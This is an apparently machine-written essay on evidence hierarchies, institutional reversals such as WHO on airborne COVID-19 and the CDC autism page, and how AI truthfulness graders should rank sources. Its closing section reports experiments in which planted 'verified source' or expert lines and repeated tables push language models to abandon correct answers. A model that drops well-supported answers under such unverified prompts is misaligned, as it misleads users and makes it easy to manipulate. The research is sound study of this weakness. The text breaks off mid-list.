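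Reviewers can lower a rating because the studies are prone to bias, contradict one another, address a somewhat different question or give an imprecise answer, or because researchers seem to have left unwelcome results unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational evidence by up to two levels, for example if the effect is very large. They rate each outcome separately, so the same trials might provide high-quality evidence on heart attacks and low-quality evidence on quality of life.

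Stegenga argues that GRADE in effect abandons hierarchy. A standard evidence hierarchy orders studies by one property, usually randomisation, whereas GRADE uses several. Stegenga sees no reason to let randomisation determine the initial rating once assessors accept that other properties matter.

Part of the hierarchy remains. If a set of randomised trials and a set of observational studies each have one serious fault, and nothing else raises or lowers their ratings, the trials fall from high to moderate and the observational studies from low to very low. The ratings end up two levels apart even though the fault is the same. However, observational studies that show a very large effect can reach high, and trials with two serious faults drop to low.

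So GRADE keeps a strong presumption that randomised evidence is typically better, but lets assessors correct that presumption case by case. Jerkert's reading describes this better than Stegenga's claim, which is true only if "hierarchy" means an order that nothing else can change.

Stegenga would replace hierarchies with quality assessment tools, which score a study on many features. One tool combines the answers to 24 questions, on matters such as randomisation, blinding and statistical methods, into an overall score. The designers of a tool can weight each feature as they see fit, whereas in GRADE a feature can move the rating by only one or two whole levels.

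That freedom is also a weakness, because designers have to justify the weights. Suppose each of 24 questions is worth one point. A trial whose doctors chose which patients got the new drug, and knew who was taking it, might lose two points and score 22. A randomised and blinded trial with a careless write-up might lose six and score 18. The biased trial ranks higher because its good write-up offsets faults that could have produced the entire result.

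Jerkert adds that scientists have no agreed way to measure the strength of evidence, and that most scales in use only put studies in order, even when they use numbers. If so, a four-point gap between two studies has no definite meaning, and scores add less information to a ranking than Stegenga supposes. Stegenga admits that people shouldn't overestimate the rigour of these tools. Stegenga's argument shows that a good score would be better than a ranking, but not that any existing score is good enough.

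Blunt objects that GRADE directs attention to a treatment's average effect and away from how much the effect varies, and the same objection would apply to most scores. One painkiller might cut every patient's pain by a quarter, while another cuts it by half in some patients and does nothing for the rest. Both could have the same average effect and excellent evidence behind them, but a doctor would want to know which kind of drug it was.

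Simple lists also remain popular. In *Are hierarchies history?*, Blunt found that Google searches for hierarchies of evidence had begun to overtake searches for evidence-based medicine, and that GRADE didn't appear among the related searches. Search traffic is weak evidence about what doctors do, but these results don't suggest that GRADE has replaced the older lists.

### How often do trials and observational studies disagree?

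Ranking randomised trials above observational studies would matter little if the two usually gave the same answers. In *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs*, Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reviews that compared the two on the same medical questions. Their main analysis drew on 34 reviews, covering 2,138 trials and 2,785 observational studies.

They divided the effect found in trials by the effect found in observational studies. For example, if trials show that a drug lowers the risk of death to 0.81 times its usual level, and observational studies show 0.75 times, the ratio is 0.81 ÷ 0.75 = 1.08. A ratio of 1 means the two effects are the same.

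The average ratio was 1.08, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.15. The previous edition, from 2014, found the same average from 14 reviews, with a wider interval of 0.96 to 1.22. The small difference disappeared where observational researchers had used propensity scores, a method of comparing patients who were about equally likely to get the treatment. The ratio in those studies was 1.00, though the interval ran from 0.86 to 1.17.

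Toews and colleagues rated their own evidence with GRADE. They lowered the rating one level for risk of bias and another because the reviews' results varied more than they could explain, which left it at "low".

An average near 1 can also hide large disagreements, because observational studies that overstate a benefit can offset those that understate it. Toews and colleagues could directly inspect 28 pairs of results. In ten of those pairs, one kind of study probably suggested benefit and the other harm. The confidence intervals overlapped in every pair, so chance may explain many of these conflicts.

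Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured the disagreements more directly in *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*. They took 346 meta-analyses of drugs that had pooled randomised and non-randomised studies, and calculated a separate result for each kind of study. They too found no clear average difference between the two. But the two results led to different statistical conclusions about a drug's benefit or harm in 130 of the meta-analyses (37.6%), and in 54 (15.6%) they differed by more than chance would explain.

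For an answer key, those 130 cases matter more than the average. A key has to give a verdict on each drug, and two wrong answers count as two errors even if they are wrong in opposite directions. In more than a third of these meta-analyses, the verdict could depend on which kind of study the key was based on.

The figures don't show which kind of study was right. As Worrall pointed out about earlier comparisons, people can conclude that observational studies exaggerate only if they already assume that trials are accurate. But there is some independent reason to trust randomisation. Salcher-Konrad and colleagues found that effects were 19% smaller, on average, in randomised studies than in experiments where researchers assigned treatments without randomising, which is the kind of gap selection bias would produce.

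Two studies can conflict without either being wrong. *Evaluating agreement between bodies of evidence* compared trials with cohort studies and found the most variation where the two had studied different patients, treatments or outcomes. In such cases, both may be right about the people they studied, as Cartwright would expect.

Taken together, these results support a preference for good randomised trials when a treatment's benefit is in question. They don't support ignoring everything else.

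### From studies to publishers

Stegenga's point about ideal and actual studies applies with more force to publishers. All properly randomised trials share at least one safeguard, because nobody chooses who gets the treatment. A health agency's name doesn't guarantee that its publications share any. The agency may publish a guideline that experts spent two years writing, a web page updated by an intern, and a press release, and a source hierarchy ranks all three the same.

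Top-ranked official statements may vary in quality as much as trials do, but their quality is harder to check. Reviewers could assess the 107 trials because the researchers had published reports on them. An agency's page often gives a conclusion without the studies behind it.

Evaluators of AI truthfulness would also need a separate ranking, and separate checks of reliability, for each kind of question. A national statistics office is an excellent source on the poverty rate but a poor one on what causes poverty. A drug regulator may know more than anyone about a drug's benefits when it approves the drug, yet learn of a rare side effect only after hospitals report it.

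A ranking of publishers loses information in the same way, because it doesn't record how much more reliable one publisher is than the next.

The objection about combining evidence applies only partly to rankings of sources, because a trial contributes one result, whereas an agency may have read every trial and cohort study on a subject before it reached a view. If evaluators follow an agency over five journals, they ignore the journals' findings only if the agency didn't take them into account, for example because they came out after its review. The date and reference list of an official statement may therefore matter more than the standing of the body that issued it.

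Cartwright's objection affects questions that require extending a result to new cases, such as whether a school programme raises test scores. An education ministry that cites a successful trial in one city has shown only that the programme worked there. The objection doesn't affect a question about a country's poverty rate in 2020, because the answer only has to hold for that country and year.

The Russo–Williamson thesis is narrower still, because it concerns only claims about causes. It doesn't apply to questions such as who signed a treaty or how many people live in Lagos.

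Worrall's argument about unbalanced groups doesn't apply to rankings of publishers, since nobody assigns facts to publishers at random. The reply to Worrall is that randomised trials earn their high rank because statisticians can work out how far chance is likely to distort their results. The case for ranking publishers is weaker because it lacks this defence. Nobody can derive the error rate of a ministry or a newspaper from the way it works, so evaluators can justify its rank only by its track record.

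Jerkert's question about what the order means is just as important when ranking publishers. Most people would accept that a national health agency is typically more reliable than a newspaper, but the strict priority rule needs the much stronger claim that one agency statement outweighs any number of newspapers. The Oxford levels had the more modest purpose of helping busy people decide where to look first, and graders could use a ranking of publishers in the same way.

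## When have the highest-ranked sources been wrong?

Respected institutions have made some serious mistakes. A reversal happens when new evidence overturns a top-ranked source's position or the source itself abandons it.

Some reversals support rankings. When a large trial corrects a belief based on weaker studies, people who rank evidence by method are the first to get the right answer. Other reversals count against rankings because an official body rejected a correct claim for years while lower-ranked evidence supported it. An institution can also drop a correct position without new evidence, for example because its leadership changed. An answer key should be judged in each case by which true statements it would have marked false, and for how long.

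### Trials that corrected expert opinion

Hormone replacement therapy gives women oestrogen after the menopause, often with a second hormone, progestin. In 1991, researchers who had followed about 48,000 American nurses for up to ten years reported that those taking oestrogen had roughly half the rate of serious heart disease of those who had never taken it. Other observational studies found much the same, and in 1992 the American College of Physicians advised that women with heart disease, or at increased risk of it, were likely to benefit from hormones.

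The Women's Health Initiative, a trial funded by the US government, tested whether hormone therapy prevents heart disease by randomly assigning 16,608 women to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial in 2002, about three years early. The women on hormones had 29% more heart attacks and deaths from heart disease, 41% more strokes and 26% more breast cancer, though fewer hip fractures. The extra risk to any one woman was small, with about seven more cases of heart disease a year per 10,000 women treated. Unlike the RECORD trial of rosiglitazone, it counted heart disease separately from unrelated hospital stays, so the harm was visible.

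From 1992 to 2002, an answer key based on the college's advice would have marked "hormone therapy does not prevent heart disease" as false. Evaluators who ranked trials above observational studies would have corrected the key by 2002, and would have had good reason to doubt it from 1998, when a smaller trial found no overall benefit in women who already had heart disease.

This case supports ranking study methods, but it gives little support for ranking publishers. The American College of Physicians would be near the top of most source hierarchies, and it was wrong. Before the trials, anyone who ranked evidence by method would also have wrongly concluded that hormones protect the heart, because observational studies were the best evidence available.

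The trial's result later proved too simple. Its participants were 63 on average, and many were more than ten years past menopause, while most of the nurses had started hormones soon after menopause. Hernán and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the nurses' records as if they came from a trial and found that this difference and the length of follow-up explained most of the conflict between the two studies. In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would remove most of the prominent warnings it had put on these drugs after the trial. An answer key that recorded only "hormones cause heart disease" would still have been wrong, at least for younger women.

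The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) provides clearer support for rankings of evidence. People who have had a heart attack often get extra heartbeats, and those who get many are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so many cardiologists inferred that they would save lives. The Food and Drug Administration approved flecainide in 1985 and encainide in 1986.

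CAST enrolled patients only if a drug had already suppressed their extra beats. The researchers then assigned them at random to keep taking the drug or switch to a placebo, and stopped this part of the trial in April 1989 because too many patients on the drugs were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5%).

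For about four years, an answer key based on leading cardiologists' opinion would have marked "flecainide raises the risk of death after a heart attack" as false. A key based on the regulator might have had no answer, because it had approved the drugs to treat irregular heartbeats, not to prevent deaths. Under the strict priority rule, the question would then have passed to the next source on the list, which could easily have been the cardiologists.

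The cardiologists had a plausible mechanism, and the drugs had the intended effect on the heartbeat. This case is the best argument for ranking reasoning about mechanisms lowest in an evidence hierarchy, as the Oxford levels do.

### Ulcers and airborne viruses

For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on too much acid, and often on stress. In 1984, the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported on stomach examinations of 100 patients. They found a bacterium, later named *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 patients with an ulcer just below the stomach and 18 of the 22 with an ulcer in the stomach itself. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacterium and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer.

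The early evidence that Helicobacter pylori causes ulcers came from a series of patients and Barry Marshall's experiment on himself, both of which rank near the bottom of the Oxford levels of evidence. Specialists also reasonably objected that many healthy people carry the bacterium and that an ulcer might make it easier for bacteria to settle. Better evidence came in 1988, from a trial by Marshall, Warren and colleagues. Ulcers returned within a year in 21% of the patients whose infection had cleared and in 84% of those whose infection had persisted.

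In February 1994, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for every ulcer patient infected with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. For the ten years before that, an answer key based on textbooks and official advice would have marked "most stomach ulcers are caused by bacteria" as false.

Atwood (2004), in *Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?*, argued that doctors accepted the idea that bacteria cause ulcers about as fast as the evidence justified, although the story is often told as one of lone geniuses against a closed-minded profession. This argument works well for the early years, when the evidence showed only that ulcers and bacteria occurred together. It is weaker for the years after 1988, when evaluators who ranked evidence by method could already have changed their answer while those who deferred to official bodies were still waiting for the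 panel.

The World Health Organization (WHO) made a more confident mistake about COVID-19. On 28 March 2020, it announced on Twitter: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It held that the virus spread mainly through coughs, sneezes and speech, in droplets heavy enough to fall to the ground within a metre or two. If the virus also travels in much smaller particles that float like smoke, keeping a short distance isn't enough, and people indoors need ventilation and good masks.

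There was already some evidence that the virus spread through floating particles. Earlier that month, a singer with symptoms had attended a choir rehearsal in Washington State, and 52 of the other 60 people there later became confirmed or probable cases. Scientists who study airborne particles argued that droplets could hardly have reached so many people. In July 2020, 239 scientists backed an appeal by Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton for health bodies to recognise airborne spread.

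WHO changed its position in steps:

- On 9 July 2020, it conceded that airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms could not be ruled out.
- On 30 April 2021, it stated on its website that the virus can spread in such rooms because small particles stay suspended or travel further than a metre.
- On 23 December 2021, it used the word "airborne" for ordinary spread between people.

WHO's flat denial that the virus was airborne lasted a little over three months, but WHO took almost 21 months to say plainly that it was. A model that told a school in April 2020 to open its windows because the virus floats in the air would have been right, but an answer key based on WHO would have marked its explanation as false.

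Moving down the list wouldn't have helped much. In March 2021, a systematic review funded by WHO could reach no firm conclusion about airborne spread because too few researchers had grown live virus from air samples. Greenhalgh and colleagues (2021), in *Ten scientific reasons in support of airborne transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, replied that nobody had ever grown measles or tuberculosis from room air, though both are airborne. They relied on many kinds of evidence, including outbreaks, infections between caged animals connected only by an air duct, and far more spread indoors than outdoors. Airborne transmission explained all of this evidence, though none of it would rank high in an evidence hierarchy.

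The thin evidence in March 2020 and the shortage of protective masks for health workers would have been good reasons for WHO to say it didn't know whether COVID-19 was airborne, but they didn't justify announcing as fact that it wasn't. A well-calibrated model might have given airborne spread a probability of 50% at the time, and it would have lost points under an answer key based on WHO's statement for not putting the probability at zero.

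### A hypothesis that experts relied on

Expert opinion can also be wrong in mathematics. In the logic problem 3-SAT, a computer must decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every condition on a list, where each condition offers three ways to satisfy it. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, so trying each one quickly becomes impractical as n grows. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced what became known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the number of steps any algorithm needs on the hardest cases grows exponentially with n, and is at least 2^(δn) for some constant δ greater than zero.

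Researchers used the hypothesis to show that many other problems must be hard too. In *CSE 599I Course Notes*, Beame (2024) told students that more than 50 years of effort had barely improved on brute force and that exponential difficulty was a reasonable conjecture.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation, found by its AI, of the exponential time hypothesis, which had lasted 27 years. *The New York Times* covered it in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis says that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT has an exponent that grows at least in proportion to n, the number of variables, but the new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than n. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also posted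 a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

During those years, an answer key that treated the prevailing view as settled would have marked "3-SAT can be solved in less than exponential time" as false. But careful sources called the prevailing view a hypothesis. Ryan Williams, a prominent complexity theorist, had published estimates in 2019 that put its likelihood well below certainty, and he thought a stronger version was probably false. The mistake would have been the evaluators', for reading "most experts assume this" as "this is true".

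After the refutation, a strict ranking would have kept the old answer in the answer key until someone published a new edition, because most source hierarchies would put a company's announcement below textbooks and peer-reviewed journals. Yet anyone can run a program that checks the proof line by line, without having to trust OpenAI. When evaluators can verify a claim directly, ranking its publisher only delays the correction.

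### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

An institution can also move away from the evidence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the main US public health agency, and many evaluators would rank it first on vaccines. Until November 2025, the CDC told parents on its *Autism and Vaccines* page that studies had found no link between autism and vaccines or any vaccine ingredient. The page cited nine studies that the CDC had funded or carried out since 2003, as well as reviews by the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body.

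On 19 November 2025, the CDC replaced its *Autism and Vaccines* page with a new version. The new page kept the old heading but added an asterisk, and the text below contradicted the heading. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) describes a second, smaller change in July 2026.

| | Before 19 November 2025 | From 19 November 2025 | From late July 2026 |
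|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Vaccines do not cause autism" | Same words, with an asterisk | Unchanged |
| Main point | Studies have shown no link | "Vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim" | Unchanged |
| Note to the heading | None | The heading remains because of an agreement with a senator | Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism |

The senator, Bill Cassidy, is a doctor who chairs the Senate's health committee. He had voted to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, as health secretary after Kennedy promised to leave the CDC's statements on autism in place. Kennedy later told *The New York Times* that he had personally ordered the new text. The agency's scientists had no part in the decision, according to Debra Houry, a former CDC chief medical officer quoted in CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change,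 scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.

New evidence can't explain the change. The official reviews listed on the CDC's new page date from 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021, so all of them were available while the CDC still published the old text. The most important recent study, which Danish researchers published in July 2025, supported the old text. It covered more than 1.2 million children and found no association between the aluminium in vaccines and autism.

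The new page does cite that study, but sets two results from its supplementary material against the main finding: a higher rate of some neurodevelopmental conditions among children with moderate exposure to aluminium, and a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome for each extra milligram among children born between 2007 and 2018. In *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, FactCheck.org, which checks political claims, quoted the journal's editor, who counted more than 540 secondary comparisons in the study. If vaccines had no effect, about 27 of 540 comparisons would still pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance.

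The page also shows that an evidence hierarchy doesn't protect readers if people apply it only to the studies they dislike. The page discounts studies of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they were observational and "cannot prove causation". But researchers can't ethically run a trial that withholds a vaccine known to prevent dangerous diseases, so nobody can meet a demand for randomised evidence. Yet the same page relies on a comparison of national trends in autism and vaccine ingredients, which the psychiatry professor David Mandell described to FactCheck.org as the weakest form of epidemiological evidence.

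Some statements on the page are accurate. In 2012, the Institute of Medicine found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Studies can't rule out every possible effect, however small, but that is also true of almost anything a child eats or touches. Researchers have tested the explanations people proposed, such as a mercury-based preservative, aluminium and the number of vaccines, and have repeatedly found no link.

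Doctors and scientists reacted with alarm. Organisations representing doctors, autistic people and their families called the idea of a link between vaccines and autism outdated and disproven in a joint *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025). The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics cited more than 40 high-quality studies covering over 5.6 million people. Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link* (2025) reported that a Texas pediatrician had wondered whether someone had hacked the website. The health department defended the new text as "gold standard, evidence-based science", and Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy founded, celebrated it.

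Researchers disagreed about how much to distrust the CDC's other work. In The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025), Maureen Durkin, a professor of population health, judged most of the agency's other information on autism accurate and helpful. Eric Fombonne, a psychiatrist, would no longer trust any CDC finding unless the agency announced its analysis in advance and released all the data. If Durkin is right, evaluators can't give the whole CDC a single rank without either accepting its vaccine page or demoting a good source on other subjects.

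As of the latest reports, the page was still misleading. The July 2026 change removed the reference to Cassidy, who then agreed to support the nominee for CDC director but still called the page wrong. NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* found that the page still cited a 2010 study on the hepatitis B vaccine that the publisher had retracted in May. In August, President Trump ordered a reduction in recommended childhood vaccines. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*, reported that Kennedy's research programme had not produced evidence of a link after more than a year. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, found that by then many pediatricians no longer felt able to send families to the CDC for reliable information.

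If a truthfulness test had ranked the CDC as its top source, a model that answered "No, vaccines do not cause autism" on 18 November 2025 would have scored a point. Two days later, graders who followed the main text of the CDC's page would have marked the same answer as false, or at least unsupported, while graders who read only the heading would still have marked it as true. As of late July 2026, nothing in the source would have led graders to correct the error.

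The result depends on which official body is ranked first. In December 2025, WHO's vaccine safety committee reviewed the research again and reaffirmed that vaccines do not cause autism. Evaluators who ranked WHO first would have been right about autism that year, but in 2020 they would have been wrong about whether COVID-19 spreads through the air.

Accuracy also depends on when evaluators finalize the answer key. A key completed on 18 November 2025 and never updated would have kept the correct answer on autism, while one completed in April 2020 would have kept WHO's error. Updating helps if the source has become more accurate and hurts if it has become less accurate, but graders who consult only that source can't tell which has happened. When the source gets worse, an evaluation that follows strict priority loses exactly as much accuracy as the source does, as the earlier calculation for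 the declining agency showed.

The errors about hormones, ulcers and airborne spread were all corrected as evidence accumulated. The evidence already supported the CDC's earlier position, so another large study may not be enough to restore it. The current text could stay until the department's leadership changes, or it could change again for political reasons, as its footnote did.

### How common are reversals?

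Famous errors can't show how often top sources are wrong, because people forget the many official statements that turned out to be correct. Researchers have tried to count reversals in medicine in two large reviews.

Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Reversal*, read every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of 2,044 articles, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested a practice that was already established. The team counted a reversal when a study found the established practice no better than doing less, or than whatever it had replaced. The 363 articles divided as follows:

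| Result for the established practice | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 146 | 40% |
| Reaffirmed | 138 | 38% |
| Inconclusive | 79 | 22% |

Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) extended the search to just over 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals, mostly from 2003 to 2017, in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals*. The 396 reversals amount to about 13% of those trials.

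The two percentages have different denominators. Prasad's 40% is a share of the articles that tested established practices, whereas the 13% is a share of all the trials, including trials of new treatments, which can't reverse an established practice. The closest equivalent in Prasad's earlier review is 146 out of 1,344 articles, or 11%, so the two reviews agree fairly well.

Neither figure is the error rate of top-ranked sources, mainly because researchers don't choose practices to test at random. A trial can take years and millions of dollars, so they run one when they have some reason to doubt a practice, and editors at leading journals prefer surprising results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 established practices don't work. If researchers are good at spotting the doubtful ones, they might test 100 and include 40 of the 50 failures. They would then report a reversal rate of 40%, although only 5%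 of all the practices were mistaken.

The true rate could also be higher than such an example suggests, because a count of reversals can't include the many common treatments that nobody has properly tested. *Clinical Evidence*, a handbook from the publisher of the *BMJ*, rated about 3,000 treatments and listed roughly half as "unknown effectiveness".

The reviews also counted practices rather than statements by official bodies. Doctors may adopt an operation because colleagues recommend it, without any health agency endorsing it, and if a trial then shows that the operation is useless, no agency was wrong. A single trial can also be wrong, so some of the 396 reversals may later be overturned. All these figures come from medicine, so they don't measure how often a statistics office gets the poverty rate wrong.

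A better estimate would start with statements from a top-ranked source and follow them over time. Neuman and colleagues (2014) did this for heart disease in *Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations*. They took 619 of the strongest recommendations from 11 guidelines published between 1998 and 2007 and looked each one up in the next edition. The guideline committees had kept 495 (80%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9%) and left out 67 (11%).

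The committees were most likely to keep recommendations with the strongest evidence. They kept about 90% of those that rested on several randomised trials, compared with 81% of those based on opinion and 74% of those based on a single trial or on observational studies. Since all of these recommendations were published under the same name, an evaluator who had to rely on the guidelines would benefit from noting the evidence behind each one.

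Even this method measures how often a source reverses its position, which is not the same as how often it is wrong. A committee that never noticed its mistakes would have a perfect record. The method would also count the CDC's new page as correcting an error, when the agency had withdrawn a correct statement.

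## Do language models already defer too much to authority?

Language models often change a correct answer when the prompt attributes a different one to an expert or a "verified source". Some of this deference is reasonable, because an answer from someone who probably knows is better than a guess. But experiments from 2026 show that models also abandon well-supported answers and respond to signals that carry no information, such as the same claim printed twice. Scoring models against a ranking of sources may therefore reward a tendency that is already too strong. Nobody has tested whether such scoring also causes it.

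### When following a source is rational

Researchers usually count it as a failure when a model abandons a correct answer. But only the researchers know the answer was correct. The model has to weigh its own reasons for the answer against what the source says.

Suppose a model has to choose among four diagnoses. From what it has learned, it gives A a 70% chance and each of the others 10%. The prompt then adds that a doctor chose B. If doctors get such questions right 90% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly among the wrong answers, a doctor will choose B 90% of the time when B is right, but only 3.3% of the time when A is right. The doctor's choice multiplies the odds of B against A by 27, which makes B almost four times as likely as A. The model should switch, even if A later turns out to be correct. If it had started with 99% on A and the rest split evenly, the same choice would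 leave A about 11 times as likely as B, and the model should keep its answer.

Deference becomes authority bias when a model switches answers despite having better reason to keep its own than to accept the source's. To show this, researchers need to know how sure the model was and how reliable the source is, but few experiments measure both. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) note that a model's correct first answer may have been a lucky guess, so a switch doesn't prove that the model behaved irrationally.

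### When the source is the only clue

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models, which anyone can download, on facts about 373 invented people, buildings, products and other things. They made 7,440 pairs of tables, with the two tables in each pair differing in a single detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed the two tables to different invented sources, for example a town's civil registry and a social media user, and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. They showed every pair in both orders because models tend to favour a table based on its position.

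All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. They largely agreed on the ranking of sources, with government first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

This ranking isn't in itself a bias, because the models had no prior information about the invented people, and a civil registry is usually a more reliable source for a date of birth than a stranger is. A bigger worry is that the models rarely indicated that a question couldn't be answered. When Schuster and colleagues removed the sources, so that nothing favoured either table, and offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%.

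Repetition could overturn the ranking. The researchers set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media and presented the social media claim in three ways:

| Social media claim | Average shift towards it | Source the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, a separate table for each | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One user, the same table twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
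| Two users, one shared table | 6.2 points | Government |

The models moved by 30 points when the same user's table appeared twice, but by just six when a second user backed a single table. This is a clear bias, since only the second user could have added evidence. Networks of copied propaganda sites could exploit it.

Telling the models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer whether a table appeared once or twice. This training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 in conflicts between government and social media, even though the training had included neither kind of source. The method preserves whatever ranking the model already had, so it helps only as far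 as that ranking is sound. The researchers hold that no perfect ranking exists independent of context, partly because lobbyists can capture institutions.

Evaluators can't reliably learn how a model ranks sources by asking it. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named one kind of source as more credible but significantly favoured the other when their claims conflicted.

### When the model already had the right answer

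Other experiments use questions that models can answer from their own knowledge. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) gave 11 models exam questions in algebra, law and medicine, and added one line saying that a person of a certain rank thought a given answer was right. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Without an endorsement, it answered 54.3% correctly.

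| Endorser | Change in accuracy when the endorser is right | Change when the endorser is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

A physician's wrong answer thus reduced the model's accuracy to 18.7%, and the model also became more confident in its choices. Mammen and colleagues call this a vulnerability, which it is if anyone can type "a physician thinks" into a prompt. But a physician's right answer raised accuracy to 92.4%. If physicians are right with probability *r*, the model's expected accuracy is

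92.4% × *r* + 18.7% × (1 − *r*)

This is higher than 54.3% whenever *r* is above 48%. If physicians got 90% of the questions right, the model would score 85%. For a model that knows so little medicine, deferring to physicians is a good policy. But the student's endorsement lowered the model's accuracy whether the student was right or wrong.

Most of the models lost more accuracy when the mistaken endorser ranked higher, but some results are odd. Qwen-2.5-14B scored 11 to 19 points higher on the algebra questions with a wrong endorsement than with none. This may be because Mammen and colleagues read each model's answer from the probabilities of the option letters, without letting it write anything first. Several models did little better than chance under this method. Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, but they tested those models without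 letting them reason.

Ravikiran and Vohra ran a more informative test, because some of their prompts stated how reliable the source was. They gave four models hard multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, then repeated each question with a line attributing a wrong answer to someone. The table shows how often each model switched to that wrong answer, among the questions it had first answered correctly.

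| Model | Source right 20% of the time | Right 50% | Right 90% | "Most people" | "A subject expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 12.9% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 9.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 20.4% | 37.0% |

Claude and Gemma followed the source described as 90% reliable far more often than the one described as 20% reliable, as they should. Qwen3 followed all three sources about equally, which is a mistake however accurate its own answers were. GPT-5.4 also hardly used the stated reliability, but it may defer too little. It answered only 46% of the questions correctly on its own, so it would probably have done better by following the 90% source more often.

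In every model, the words "a subject expert" had more effect than a stated accuracy of 90%. The questions are hard, and nothing in the prompt suggests that experts get well over 90% of them right, which would justify the larger effect. Across all four models, the expert line overturned 41.1% of correct answers, and the line about most people overturned 12.5%. Together with the results on repeated tables, this suggests that models respond strongly to repeated text and much less to a report that many people agree. The smallest percentages in the table may be noise, because Ravikiran and Vohra don't report how often a model switched to the same wrong answer when the added line was irrelevant.

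In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) report the results that are hardest to excuse. They asked eight models trivia questions and let them answer in their own words. Then they added a note that began "According to the verified source, the answer is" and ended with a wrong answer. In seven of the eight models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the correct answers, with GPT-5.4 at the low end and Grok-4.20 at the high end. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion overturned the fewest answers and a claim of verification the most, although both named the same wrong answer.

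Gemini-3.1-Pro was the exception, changing only 0.6% of its correct answers. Kumar and Chopra could extract an answer from 77% of its responses, compared with more than 91% for every other model. But Gemini would probably still have resisted the note better than the other seven models even if all its unreadable responses had followed it.

Grok-4.20 answered about 91% of the questions correctly without the note. By the Track Record Argument, it should on average have followed the source only if the source was right more than 91% of the time. The only evidence for that in the prompt was the word "verified", which anyone can type. Grok must also have been more confident in some answers than in others, yet with the note it abandoned 88% of its correct ones.

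The models deferred much less to users than to the verified source. When a user claimed to be a domain expert and gave the wrong answer, Grok's error rate rose by less than one point, compared with 80 points for the source. GPT-5.4's error rate rose by about 35 points with the source and fell slightly with the user. Neither the user nor the source offered any proof, so the prompt gave the models no basis for treating the source as more reliable.

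Kumar and Chopra also found signs that the two kinds of deference work differently inside the models. They compared a model's internal activity with and without each kind of endorsement, which gave them one pattern of activity for sources and another for users. Then they removed one pattern at a time:

- In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, removing the source pattern lowered agreement with a wrong source by 78 points and left agreement with a wrong user slightly higher. Removing the user pattern lowered agreement with the source by only nine points.
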